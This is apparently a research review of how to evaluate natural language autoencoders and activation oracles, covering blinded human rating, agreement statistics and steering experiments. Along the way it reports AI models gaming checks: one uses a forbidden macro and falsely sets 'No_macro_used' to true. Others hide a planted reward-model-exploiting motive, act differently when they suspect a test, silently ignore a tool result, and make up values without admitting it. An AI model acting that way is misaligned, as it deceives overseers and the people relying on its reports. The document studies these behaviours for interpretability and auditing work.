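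Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and both of their models have about 8 billion parameters. Their argument still applies because an NLA's verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the target model. Starting as a copy makes the verbalizer more likely to be right about what the target model knows, but also makes the source of a right answer harder to identify.

An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has this problem. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the NLA didn't mention it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered Haiku, and the team acknowledges that its starting weights contained implicit knowledge of the documents.

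This matters for the claim that the activation represented the study, but it hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy learned it too. The mentions were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, which suggests that they depended at least partly on the activation. A cleaner control would run the same verbalizer on activations from a Haiku that had never trained on the documents, and count how often the study came up.

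Swapping parts between NLAs can also test how much of an explanation is specific to its target model. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin tried this with released NLAs and found that one model's reconstructor could use explanations written by another model's verbalizer. The swap lost the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. Much of the text therefore seems to describe the input, which any model could have read, but the loss suggests that some of it may be specific to each model.

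### Cues in the question

An activation oracle can also take its answer from the question. When Li and colleagues reworded their questions without changing the meaning, LIT's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average. On one task, a small change of wording cut it by as much as 60%. They also added wrong suggestions to questions. For the text about the New Zealand coin, the verbalizer corrected a tentative suggestion that the currency was the forint, answering that it was the New Zealand dollar. When they instead stated that the currency must be the shekel, the verbalizer answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

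Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. One of their tests concerned sandbagging, which means deliberately giving a worse answer than one could. They could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?". The second question contains a possible answer, so an oracle can answer yes without using the activation.

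The first question has no such hint, but it presupposes that there was a reason, and a fluent model can always generate one. For a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle explained that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. The team says its minimal training recipe, which relied on a single narrow set of questions, probably made such errors worse.

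A free description gives the verbalizer less to guess from, because the prompt is the same every time. Suppose an oracle asked "Is the user Russian?" answers yes for 60% of activations that represent a Russian user and 30% of those that don't. A yes then multiplies the odds that the activation represents a Russian user by 60/30, or 2. Suppose also that a free description mentions Russian for 20% of the activations that represent a Russian user and 0.5% of those that don't. A mention multiplies these odds by 20/0.5, or 40, so it is much stronger evidence than a yes, although the free description misses 80% of the activations that represent a Russian user.

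The important number in this calculation is the 0.5%, the rate at which the word appears when it shouldn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on this from five conversations in which Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer evidently wasn't mentioning foreign languages at random.

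But verbalizers do repeat some claims across activations. After the preparatory stage of the Carthage experiment, every explanation included a call to destroy Carthage, though nobody had asked about it. Reinforcement learning removed that sentence because it was the same for every activation. It is less likely to remove a claim that recurs only with a particular subject, such as a king's name that appears whenever the text concerns his dynasty. A free description that names a king is therefore weak evidence that the model was representing him, unless the verbalizer rarely names him for other texts about the same dynasty. Researchers can measure that rate by running the verbalizer on such texts.

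## Blinded review by people

The audits relied on language models to judge claims, and a judge model may accept a claim merely because it fits the topic. People can check the same claims against the source text, but they have biases too. A researcher who hopes that a new training method reduces false claims may judge that method's explanations too leniently. In a *blinded review*, the raters don't know which method or condition produced a text, or which result the researchers hope for.

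Nobody appears to have published a blinded review of activation explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of their automatic grading by hand, and researchers in nearby fields have tried most of the steps a full review would need.

### Drawing the sample and hiding its origin

The review starts with a random draw of activations, before anyone has read an explanation. Researchers who choose cases after reading the explanations will pick striking ones. That is reasonable for a case study, but the error rate in those cases may not be typical. A program could instead pick documents at random and one token position in each. The verbalizer then generates one explanation per activation, and nobody may regenerate a poor one.

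Next, someone who doesn't know where the explanations come from splits them into claims. They must use the same instructions for every method being compared.

The raters must not know the method, the training checkpoint, the automatic scores or the hypothesis. Suppose one claim in ten is borderline, such as "building work" for a renovation, and a rater would normally accept half of these. If the rater expects late checkpoints to be worse and rejects all their borderline claims, the measured error rate for those checkpoints rises by five percentage points, nearly half of the largest rise that Lek and colleagues found during training.

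*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a study of changing models' behaviour by adding vectors to their activations, shows a good way to blind reviewers. Two volunteers who had taken no part in the experiments scored 180 of the models' responses from 0 to 10. Each saw the responses in a different random order, without knowing which model wrote a response, how strong the intervention was, or what the automatic score was. They also marked the passage they based each score on.

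Activation explanations are harder to blind because their style can reveal their source. Late NLA checkpoints write worse than early ones, and an NLA's paragraphs under bold headings differ visibly from an oracle's short answer. When raters judge accuracy, researchers can hide the style by presenting single claims as plain sentences, with claims from all the methods mixed together. They can also ask raters afterwards to guess where some of the items came from. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

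Researchers write down the rubric and the planned analysis before the first rating. The rubric has to specify, for example, whether "Gellell" gets any credit for resembling "Grizzell", and whether a claim about tone needs a supporting quotation. If the researchers make these choices after seeing the ratings, they can try several options and report the most flattering result.

### Rating the writing before the facts

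Raters judge how well each explanation is written before they see the source text, then get the source text and judge the claims. If they did both at once, a rater who notices that the museum has the wrong name might also mark down the writing, and smooth writing might make a rater less careful about the name. Lek and colleagues separate the two tasks for their automatic judges, and text-generation researchers have long separated them for human raters.

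In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) conjecture that crowd workers rating fluency mistook errors of meaning for bad writing. On one dataset, the workers rated the fluency of the paper's system, which turns structured data into sentences, 0.69 points higher than an older system's on a seven-point scale, although a standard automatic score separated the two by only 0.7 points out of 100. One of the texts contained the phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but gives a person's name as a length. However, the older system also left placeholders like "PATIENT-1" in some sentences, which would lower its fluency rating too.

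Some errors can lower a fluency rating even when raters don't see the source. In the runway example, a rater can tell without the source that a person's name can't be a length. Withholding the source helps with errors like "Thornby Museum", which read well. Harkous and colleagues therefore also asked a separate question about accuracy, and told workers to ignore grammar and style when answering it.

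Freitag and Roy (2018), in *Unsupervised Natural Language Generation with Denoising Autoencoders*, had crowd workers rate the fluency of three systems' descriptions of restaurants. The workers then saw the underlying data and rated how much of the information each text contained and how much false or extra information it added. Three people rated each text. The least fluent system averaged 4.01 out of 5 for fluency and the most fluent 4.70, but both scored 0.05 for false information, where 0 means none. Ranking these systems by fluency would therefore not have shown which one added more false information. However, all the texts contained so little of it that the study could hardly have found a large difference.

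*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein, 2025) is a more recent example, which evaluates models that generate sentences from graphs of their meaning. Six students rated each text's fluency from 1 ("nonsense") to 4 ("flawless") before seeing the reference sentence, then rated how much of the reference's meaning the text conveyed. An untrained baseline scored about 0.70 on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference, but people gave it only 1.44 for fluency and 1.37 for meaning. Another model's automatic score for Navajo was 0.80, yet speakers of Navajo and Arápaho judged its output in their languages to be nonsense. The researchers discovered the problem only because they asked people, although a current language model judging English is far more reliable than that measure was on Navajo.

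Freitag and Roy's questions are better suited to activation explanations than the scale Markle and colleagues used for meaning, which gives the same low rating to a text that loses much of the meaning and to one that adds much to it. On such a scale, it would be hard to tell an explanation that leaves out the museum's name from one that invents a name.

### Control items with known answers

The raters will make mistakes too, and the researchers can estimate how many by mixing in items whose answers they already know.

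One kind of control is an explanation of a different activation, which the raters unknowingly compare with the wrong source text. Some of its claims will pass anyway because they fit many texts. Denamganaï defines the informativeness of a claim in terms of μ, the share of activations for which it is true:

informativeness = −log μ

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If reviewers accept "the text is a news report" for one in four unrelated texts, the claim carries 2 bits. If they accept "the text is about a museum reopening" for one in 1,024, it carries 10 bits. A claim that is true of every text, such as "the model is processing text", carries 0 bits. A verbalizer that wrote only such claims would have a perfect accuracy rate, so the review should report how informative the accepted claims are as well as how many there are.

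The other kind is a rival with one altered fact. Denamganaï altered explanations that could already be false, but a review can avoid this by starting from statements that the researchers have checked against the source. They leave some as they are ("The museum in the text is the Ellerby Museum") and change one fact in others. The raters' answers then give two rates: *r*, the share of correct statements they accept, and *a*, the share of altered statements they accept. If *s* is the true share of supported claims in the verbalizer's explanations, the share that raters accept will be

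accepted = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (accepted − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

Suppose raters accept 95% of the correct statements, 10% of the altered statements and 25% of the verbalizer's claims. The share of the verbalizer's claims that are true is then (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 18%. When most claims are false, even a low rate of wrong acceptances adds many false claims to the accepted ones. The correction assumes that raters err as often on the verbalizer's claims as on the controls, so the altered statements should resemble the verbalizer's usual errors.

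### Measuring and settling disagreement

At least two people should rate every claim independently. With only one, nobody can tell a careless verdict from a hard case. Suppose that two raters, A and B, judge 200 claims from 20 explanations:

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A: not supported | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

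They agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. Some of this agreement would occur even if they rated at random. A accepts 30% of claims and B accepts 20%, so by chance they would agree on

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 62%

*Cohen's kappa* is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, which *Lies We Can See* (2026) applies to its own human raters, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial". The bands are conventions, and the value in this example reaches "substantial" only after rounding. The table is more informative because it shows that in 25 of the 30 disagreements, A accepted a claim that B rejected. A therefore probably reads the rubric more generously, which a practice round on separate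 items would have revealed before the review began.

Correlation, another common measure, would not reflect such a difference in strictness. Markle and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between their raters of English fluency, which would be the same if one rater had scored every text a point lower.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) warns of a different weakness in kappa, which appears when nearly all items get the same verdict. For the released Qwen NLA, the automatic judge found about 93% of claims unsupported. Two people who each found that share unsupported would agree by chance on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of claims. If they agreed on 95%, kappa would be 0.62, but if they agreed on 90%, it would be 0.23. On 200 claims, ten more disagreements would lower kappa by that much. A review should therefore publish the full table of counts along with kappa.

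The researchers also need a rule for counting the 30 disputed claims. If they count them as unsupported, the share of supported claims is 35/200, or 17.5%. If they count them as supported, it is 65/200, or 32.5%. If they drop them, it is 35/170, or 20.6%. A team that chose the rule after seeing the ratings could move its result by 15 percentage points without changing any of them.

Published studies resolve disagreements between raters in different ways. Harkous and colleagues counted a tie as "inaccurate". In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 17 of the 180 responses had two scores that differed by three points or more, and these went to a third person, who was also blinded but was one of the study's authors. For *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), two experts disagreed on three of 599 items, settled two by discussion and excluded the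 last. Excluding one item in 599 is harmless, but excluding the 30 disputed claims in 200 would remove the hardest ones, so a third blinded rater from outside the team is the better choice. If this person accepts 15 of the disputed claims, the final figure is 50 of 200, or 25%.

Human ratings can also show whether an automatic judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged whether quotations fully supported clinical claims, partly supported them or did neither. Two people rated 70 of the same pairs of quotations and claims. They agreed with each other on 91.4% of the pairs. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% and the other on 88.6%. Whenever either person disagreed with the judge, the person rated the claim as better supported.

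Lek and colleagues used a later DeepSeek model for their audit. If it is also stricter than people, their figures for unsupported claims are too high. In the medical sample, the judge put ten pairs in the lowest category. One person gave more credit to two of them, and the other gave more credit to three. Ten pairs from another task are far too few to correct the audit's figures, but they are a good reason to have people recheck a sample of its "unsupported" verdicts.

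Agreement between people and a judge can be low because the categories are hard to apply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, a second annotator labelled 100 responses without seeing the first annotator's labels or the judge's. On the question of what happened to the disputed claim, kappa was 0.54 between the two people and 0.52 between a person and the judge. The categories were hard for people to apply too, so a better judge would not have helped much.

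### How precise the result is

In the example, the raters found support for 25% of 200 claims. The usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which gives 25% ± 6.0 points, or 19% to 31%. However, the claims aren't independent, because each explanation supplies ten of them. If the verbalizer mistakes a museum reopening for a football match, most of its claims about that text will be wrong together. The three invented names for Jonn Hart were also one failure, though a judge could count them as three false claims.

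Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 10 claims per explanation and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts on claims from the same explanation, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 claims provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval widens to 25% ± 11.5 points, which is too wide to determine whether false claims rise by up to 11 points during training.

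Rating more explanations narrows the interval more than rating more claims from each. If the 200 claims came from 100 explanations, two from each, the design effect would be 1.3 and the interval would be 25% ± 6.8 points, but raters would have to read 100 source texts instead of 20. The researchers can also avoid assuming a value for ρ by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing whole explanations from the sample, with replacement, and recording how much the result varies.

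None of these intervals accounts for differences between separately trained verbalizers. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs with each recipe, using different random seeds, and the results of one test varied so much between seeds that they did not use it to compare recipes. Reviewers can therefore measure a single NLA precisely and still learn little about the training method.

### Two checks by the NLA team

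Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two of their automatic graders with human verdicts. One grader judges whether an explanation refers to a test or benchmark. Two of the paper's authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with it on 97%. This distinction is hard to make because the word "evaluation" can appear in either kind of explanation. The phrase "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context" counts as a reference to testing, but "careful evaluation of multiple sources" does not.

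Agreement of 97% on 186 explanations means five or six disagreements. How good this is depends on how many of the explanations mentioned testing. Kappa would be about 0.94 if half did, but about 0.68 if only one in twenty did. False alarms are a particular concern because the team counts a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the grader flags any one of 50 explanations from it. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently of one another, would flag about 40% of transcripts whose explanations never mentioned testing. A sample of 186 is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. The team has better evidence from 50 ordinary coding transcripts, of which the grader flagged only two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

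Even perfect agreement would show only that the grader can tell whether a text mentions being evaluated. If a verbalizer invented a reference to a benchmark, the grader and both authors would be right to mark it as a mention, even if the target model did not believe it was being evaluated. The team says that this belief cannot be observed, and instead used experiments to test the link between mentions and belief.

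The other check concerned 22 reports by AI agents that had investigated a model with a hidden aim. A grader decided whether each report had found the root cause of the model's behaviour. Two authors graded the reports by hand, revised the grader's rubric until its verdicts matched theirs, then froze the rubric and applied it to all the reports. Freezing it was good practice because it prevented anyone from adjusting the rubric later to suit the results. But the match on those 22 reports is not evidence that the grader is accurate, because the authors revised the rubric to produce it. To test the grader's accuracy, they would have needed to grade new reports by hand.

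One revision to the rubric also deserves a blinded test. The team thought an earlier version gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from inside the model instead of from its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. The change is reasonable, and it applied equally to agents that used sparse autoencoders, which still did not reliably improve those agents' results. But agents with an NLA could benefit from the change, and the same team had developed the NLA. The paper does not describe either check as blinded.

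### Crowd workers and neuron labels

Human ratings are expensive, particularly when a test has to cover more than a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues made it cheaper to test neuron labels in vision networks (*Beyond Top Activations*, CVPR 2026). Their raters look at images and say whether the concept in the label is present.

Most randomly drawn images neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, so most ratings of them are wasted. Oikarinen and colleagues used *importance sampling*, in which a vision model helps choose images likely to be informative. They then weighted each image to correct for how often this procedure selects it. In their experiments, the method needed about one-thirteenth as many images to reach the same accuracy.

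Their other technique pools the ratings with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how common the concept is and how often workers err. Suppose that 5% of images show a dog, that each worker is wrong 10% of the time, and that two of three workers report a dog. A majority vote would accept this. But the odds that there is a dog are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.9 / 0.1)² × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of only 32%. If all three workers report a dog, the probability is 97%. Pooling of this kind cut the number of ratings needed per image by about three times, and the two techniques together cut the cost by about 40 times. My example assumes that workers err independently, though an ambiguous image could mislead all three.

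Pooling would also work for activation explanations, where supported claims can be as rare as the dogs in this example. Importance sampling would have to be adapted, because an activation explanation has no other inputs to sample. Researchers could instead oversample the claims on which several automatic judges disagree, as *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* did. If such claims are 10% of the total but half of the rated sample, each should have one-ninth of the weight of any other claim. Otherwise, the disputed claims will have too much influence on the final accuracy rate.

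Crowd workers may also be poorly suited to rating these explanations. They can recognise a dog without training, but a claim about a code library or a Korean dynasty can be hard for them to check, even with the source text at hand. Raters who don't understand a claim may prefer simple explanations to accurate ones.

### Claims that reading cannot settle

The rubric needs a "cannot judge" option for claims about the model's processing, like the automatic judge's "not assessed" verdict. Raters should choose it for all such claims, no matter how likely they seem.

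Raters may find it hard not to accept an explanation because it is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead the grader. A rater who reads the script can confirm that it contains a macro and a false statement about macros, and will probably find the explanation convincing. But a verbalizer that had picked up only the macro and the variable could have inferred the intent to mislead from those two facts, just as the rater would.

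Blinded raters can judge claims about a model's processing if they have an answer key. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two graduate students independently rated AI agents' descriptions of the parts of a *circuit*, a set of components that performs a task inside a network. They compared each description with the component's known role, without knowing which model had written it. Nobody has such a key for Claude Mythos Preview. If two blinded raters agreed that it had meant to deceive its grader, their agreement would show only that both found this a natural reading of the script.

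## Testing claims about the model's own processing

Nobody can tell from the script Claude Mythos Preview wrote whether it meant to deceive its grader, because that is a fact about its computation. To test a claim about that computation, researchers can change the internal state that an explanation describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Otherwise, they need a case where they already know the answer because they planted it in the model or measured it separately.

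### Steering with an edited explanation

An NLA makes interventions easy to set up, because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot. They took the explanation at the end of the first line and rewrote everything in it that concerned the rabbit rhyme: "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

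Δ = (reconstruction from the edited text) − (reconstruction from the original text)

They then added a vector in this direction to the target model's own activation *h* at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet:

*h* → *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length keeps only its direction. Multiplying by α and the length of *h* sets the strength, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation.

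At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. The team puts the success rate at only about half, because many completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a vector that pushes the model towards those words. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to use "rabbit", since Δ would push towards "mouse" even if the verbalizer had only guessed the rabbit. A stricter test replaces the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, instead of adding Δ at an adjustable strength. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The plan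 in Opus may therefore be mostly at another layer or spread over several tokens, as the team suggests.

Another weakness of the rhyme experiment is that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so steering might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A line of code in the model's standing instructions gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer. Without the code, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations at the last character of the code did mention it.

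The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five of these explanations, averaged the resulting differences and added the average at that one token. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. The share of odd answers rose more than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's "latent belief" about its situation, and that its choice of number follows from that belief. They also report that small changes to the prompt can switch the model between even and odd, and that the setup does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

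Steering could raise the share of odd answers merely by erasing the information about the reward, because Opus gives odd numbers when there is no reward. The random vector doesn't control for this well, since it is unlikely to erase anything in particular. A better control would be to change "reward" to an unrelated word such as "recipe". If the share of odd answers rose just as much, the model would be responding to the loss of the reward and not to a penalty.

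Šekrst and Geld accept that the state at this token influences the choice, but propose a weaker reading of the result. Since Δ is built from the edited words, adding it may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. If so, the effect doesn't show whether the original state was a belief or only a representation of the instructions. This seems right, though the result is enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether the line of code affects the answer. But the distinction is what needs settling in the case of Mythos Preview's macro, because the same edit might affect either an intention to mislead the grader or a mere representation of the rule against macros.

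### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises that it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers therefore want to detect this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, even when the model doesn't mention it. One Anthropic test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but explanations of its activations described the scenario as one constructed to manipulate it.

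Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the explanations changed too. They used the hand-checked grader described earlier, which flags a transcript if any of 50 explanations, taken from random tokens of the model's responses, refers to being tested.

They first compared evaluations with real use. The grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), which the team treated as an approximate noise level. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The 5% threshold is not very reliable, because two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 13%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% would therefore not be clearly different from ordinary coding.

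For the second comparison, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They added or subtracted this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it led to more flags and subtracting it led to fewer, even on question-answering benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test.

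Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The team warns that the measure is not calibrated. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and sampling 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise the figure even if the model stayed the same. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model said it suspected a test, and even explanations of tokens right next to these statements didn't mention the suspicion. Explanations that don't mention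 testing are therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. The team recommends using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Šekrst and Geld object that the three manipulations show only that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and real use. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The objection is strongest against the rewritten prompts, because the rewriting changed both the format and the model's likely belief about being tested. Steering did not change the prompt, but the added vector came from a prompt about being tested, so the experiment may show only that the verbalizer can detect an idea of testing that researchers added.

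Prompts that look artificial but come from real users could help to distinguish a state that represents formatting from a belief about being tested. If a student pastes an exam question into a chat, only the first should respond as it does to a benchmark. The NLA team ran a related control on real traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This traffic resembles safety tests in content, yet the rate of references to testing in the explanations was still low. Harmful content alone evidently doesn't produce these references, but the control didn't test the effect of formatting.

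*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, June 2026) compared three ways of putting Qwen2.5-7B's state into words: asking the model itself, asking an activation oracle, and reading the explanations of the released NLA. The test used 200 prompts from each of three evaluation sets. The model's own answers showed the most awareness of being evaluated, while the oracle and the NLA each detected it in under 5% of cases. This differs from the results for Opus 4.6, perhaps because Qwen is a much smaller model. The ranking is hard to interpret because every prompt came from an evaluation, so a model that always answered "evaluation" would have come first.

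The oracle mistakenly justified one answer by citing a structured format and the mention of a specific layer, which were in the oracle's own prompt and not in the target model's input. Released oracles with broader training did not make this mistake, but they detected more awareness than direct questions did in Qwen3-8B and less in Gemma-2-9B. When two methods disagree like this, at least one must be wrong about the model, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one.

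Bai also tested whether the NLA's explanations predicted the model's later output. Qwen received prompts such as a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and a judge model extracted predictions from the explanations, leaving out any that just restated the prompt. Qwen's output matched 60.8% of the predictions. It would help to know how accurate predictions from the prompt alone would be, since a storm and a ship in distress are safe guesses for a story about a lighthouse.

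### A planted motive

Researchers can know a model's motive if they trained it to have one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the altered Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study. The fabricated documents list 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from recipes with chocolate to answers that don't recommend going to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these and to hide this. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, which was the root cause of its behavior.

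Agents with an NLA could find this cause without access to the model's training data, which the team had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. The NLA also improved results for agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because a query such as "reward model" led them to the fabricated study almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

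This is good evidence that the explanations are useful to an investigator, but weaker evidence that any particular claim in them is true, because an agent can follow a false lead, drop it and still finish with the right report. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA used activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned the specific habits but never the idea behind them. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to use, so failing to find a motive at one layer is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

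When researchers haven't planted an answer to look for, they can check an explanation against other methods. Agreement with sparse autoencoder features confirms only that a theme is present in the activation. Attribution graphs are more relevant to claims about processing because they estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output.

The NLA team used an attribution graph to study a case in which Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. The user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. The attribution graph supported most of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model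 was still reading the problem, and the final answer drew on them. But the answer also drew on the tool's result, though less strongly.

The explanations in this case also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The timing makes that conclusion reasonable, but the graph does not test it because its features concern numbers.

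Šekrst and Geld argue that this is the general pattern. The NLA team advises treating explanations as hypotheses and verifying them by other means, but Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound only where it is least needed. Researchers can verify a hypothesis about arithmetic, but nobody has an independent answer to check a hypothesis about a production model's hidden aim against. This is a serious limitation, though the case of the model that switched to Russian suggests a partial way around it. The explanations led researchers to faulty training examples, which anyone with access to the data could inspect without relying on the NLA. An explanation that mentions a hidden aim might likewise lead researchers to the training data that caused the aim.

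### Knowledge, calculation and invention

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing built several tests around answers they could establish without an NLA. One set concerns knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They collected blog posts by writers of known age, prose from known periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by students with known first languages, and removed any document that revealed the answer. Then they asked Qwen3-8B to name each attribute, using 32 different wordings of the question. The model received either the document or only NLA explanations of a few activations from it.

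For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the document itself, so the explanations supplied something that the researchers could not get by prompting. In Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' tests of older verbalizers, by contrast, a model with the text did as well as one with the activations.

The verbalizer, rather than Qwen, may have worked out the author's first language. It learned to write from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and may have learned to comment on period and style. It could then infer the language from clues in the activation. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the documents do contain such clues. A fairer comparison would give the documents to a copy of Qwen trained on the same summaries.

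In another test, the researchers added a vector for one of several dozen concepts at layer 12, so they knew which concept the explanations should mention. The standard NLA, trained on layer 24, mentioned it more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. Something can therefore be present in a model's processing but hard to recover at the layer the NLA normally uses.

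Calculation that the model doesn't write out is harder to test. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer 4,913 competition-style problems with a number and no written working. They took the activation just before the answer, generated five explanations of it, and had a judge decide whether any of them mentioned a plausible method. For example, Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, would count if they suited the problem.

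A plausible method may not be the one the model used. If an activation encodes that the problem is about the roots of a quadratic, a verbalizer can add Vieta's formulas from its own training. Wrong answers are a better test than correct ones, because textbooks are full of methods that lead to correct answers, while the particular mistake behind a wrong answer would be hard to guess. If an explanation named that mistake, researchers could correct it in the text, steer the model with the difference between the vectors for the original and corrected text, and see whether the answer changed. They would also need to steer with vectors from unrelated problems, because any disturbance might be enough to change an unstable answer.

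The score for plausible methods rose in the first 100 steps of training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about methods may be in the activation but contribute too little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with content that earns more reward.

The last of these tests concerns values that the target model made up. In 62 office tasks, Qwen had to look up an identifier, a citation or a status with a broken tool. The researchers kept the episodes in which it reliably made up the missing value and didn't admit this. They then generated explanations from the made-up passage, and a judge looked for signs that the model represented the value as false, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge found such signs in only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts, so a positive result is informative.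 But it might not mean that the model knew it was lying. A verbalizer could call an invented licence number "mock" because it looks like sample data.

Results on this test varied too much between random seeds to compare training recipes, but the researchers used it to study averaging. Explanations of activations averaged over several tokens revealed the invention more often than explanations of a single activation, until the averaging window extended beyond the made-up passage.

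### Whether a cause changed the outcome

Many of the claims that matter most to an auditor are about causes. For example, when a prompt contains a misleading hint and the model gives the hinted answer, an auditor can easily see both facts, but not whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Researchers can find out by removing the hint and running the model again.

Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, followed by a question with the square next to a wrong one. In 438 cases, Qwen chose the marked wrong option but answered correctly without the square. In another 438, it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge read an explanation of the activation at the last square and estimated which kind of case it came from. Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of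 the researchers' changes to the NLA recipe helped.

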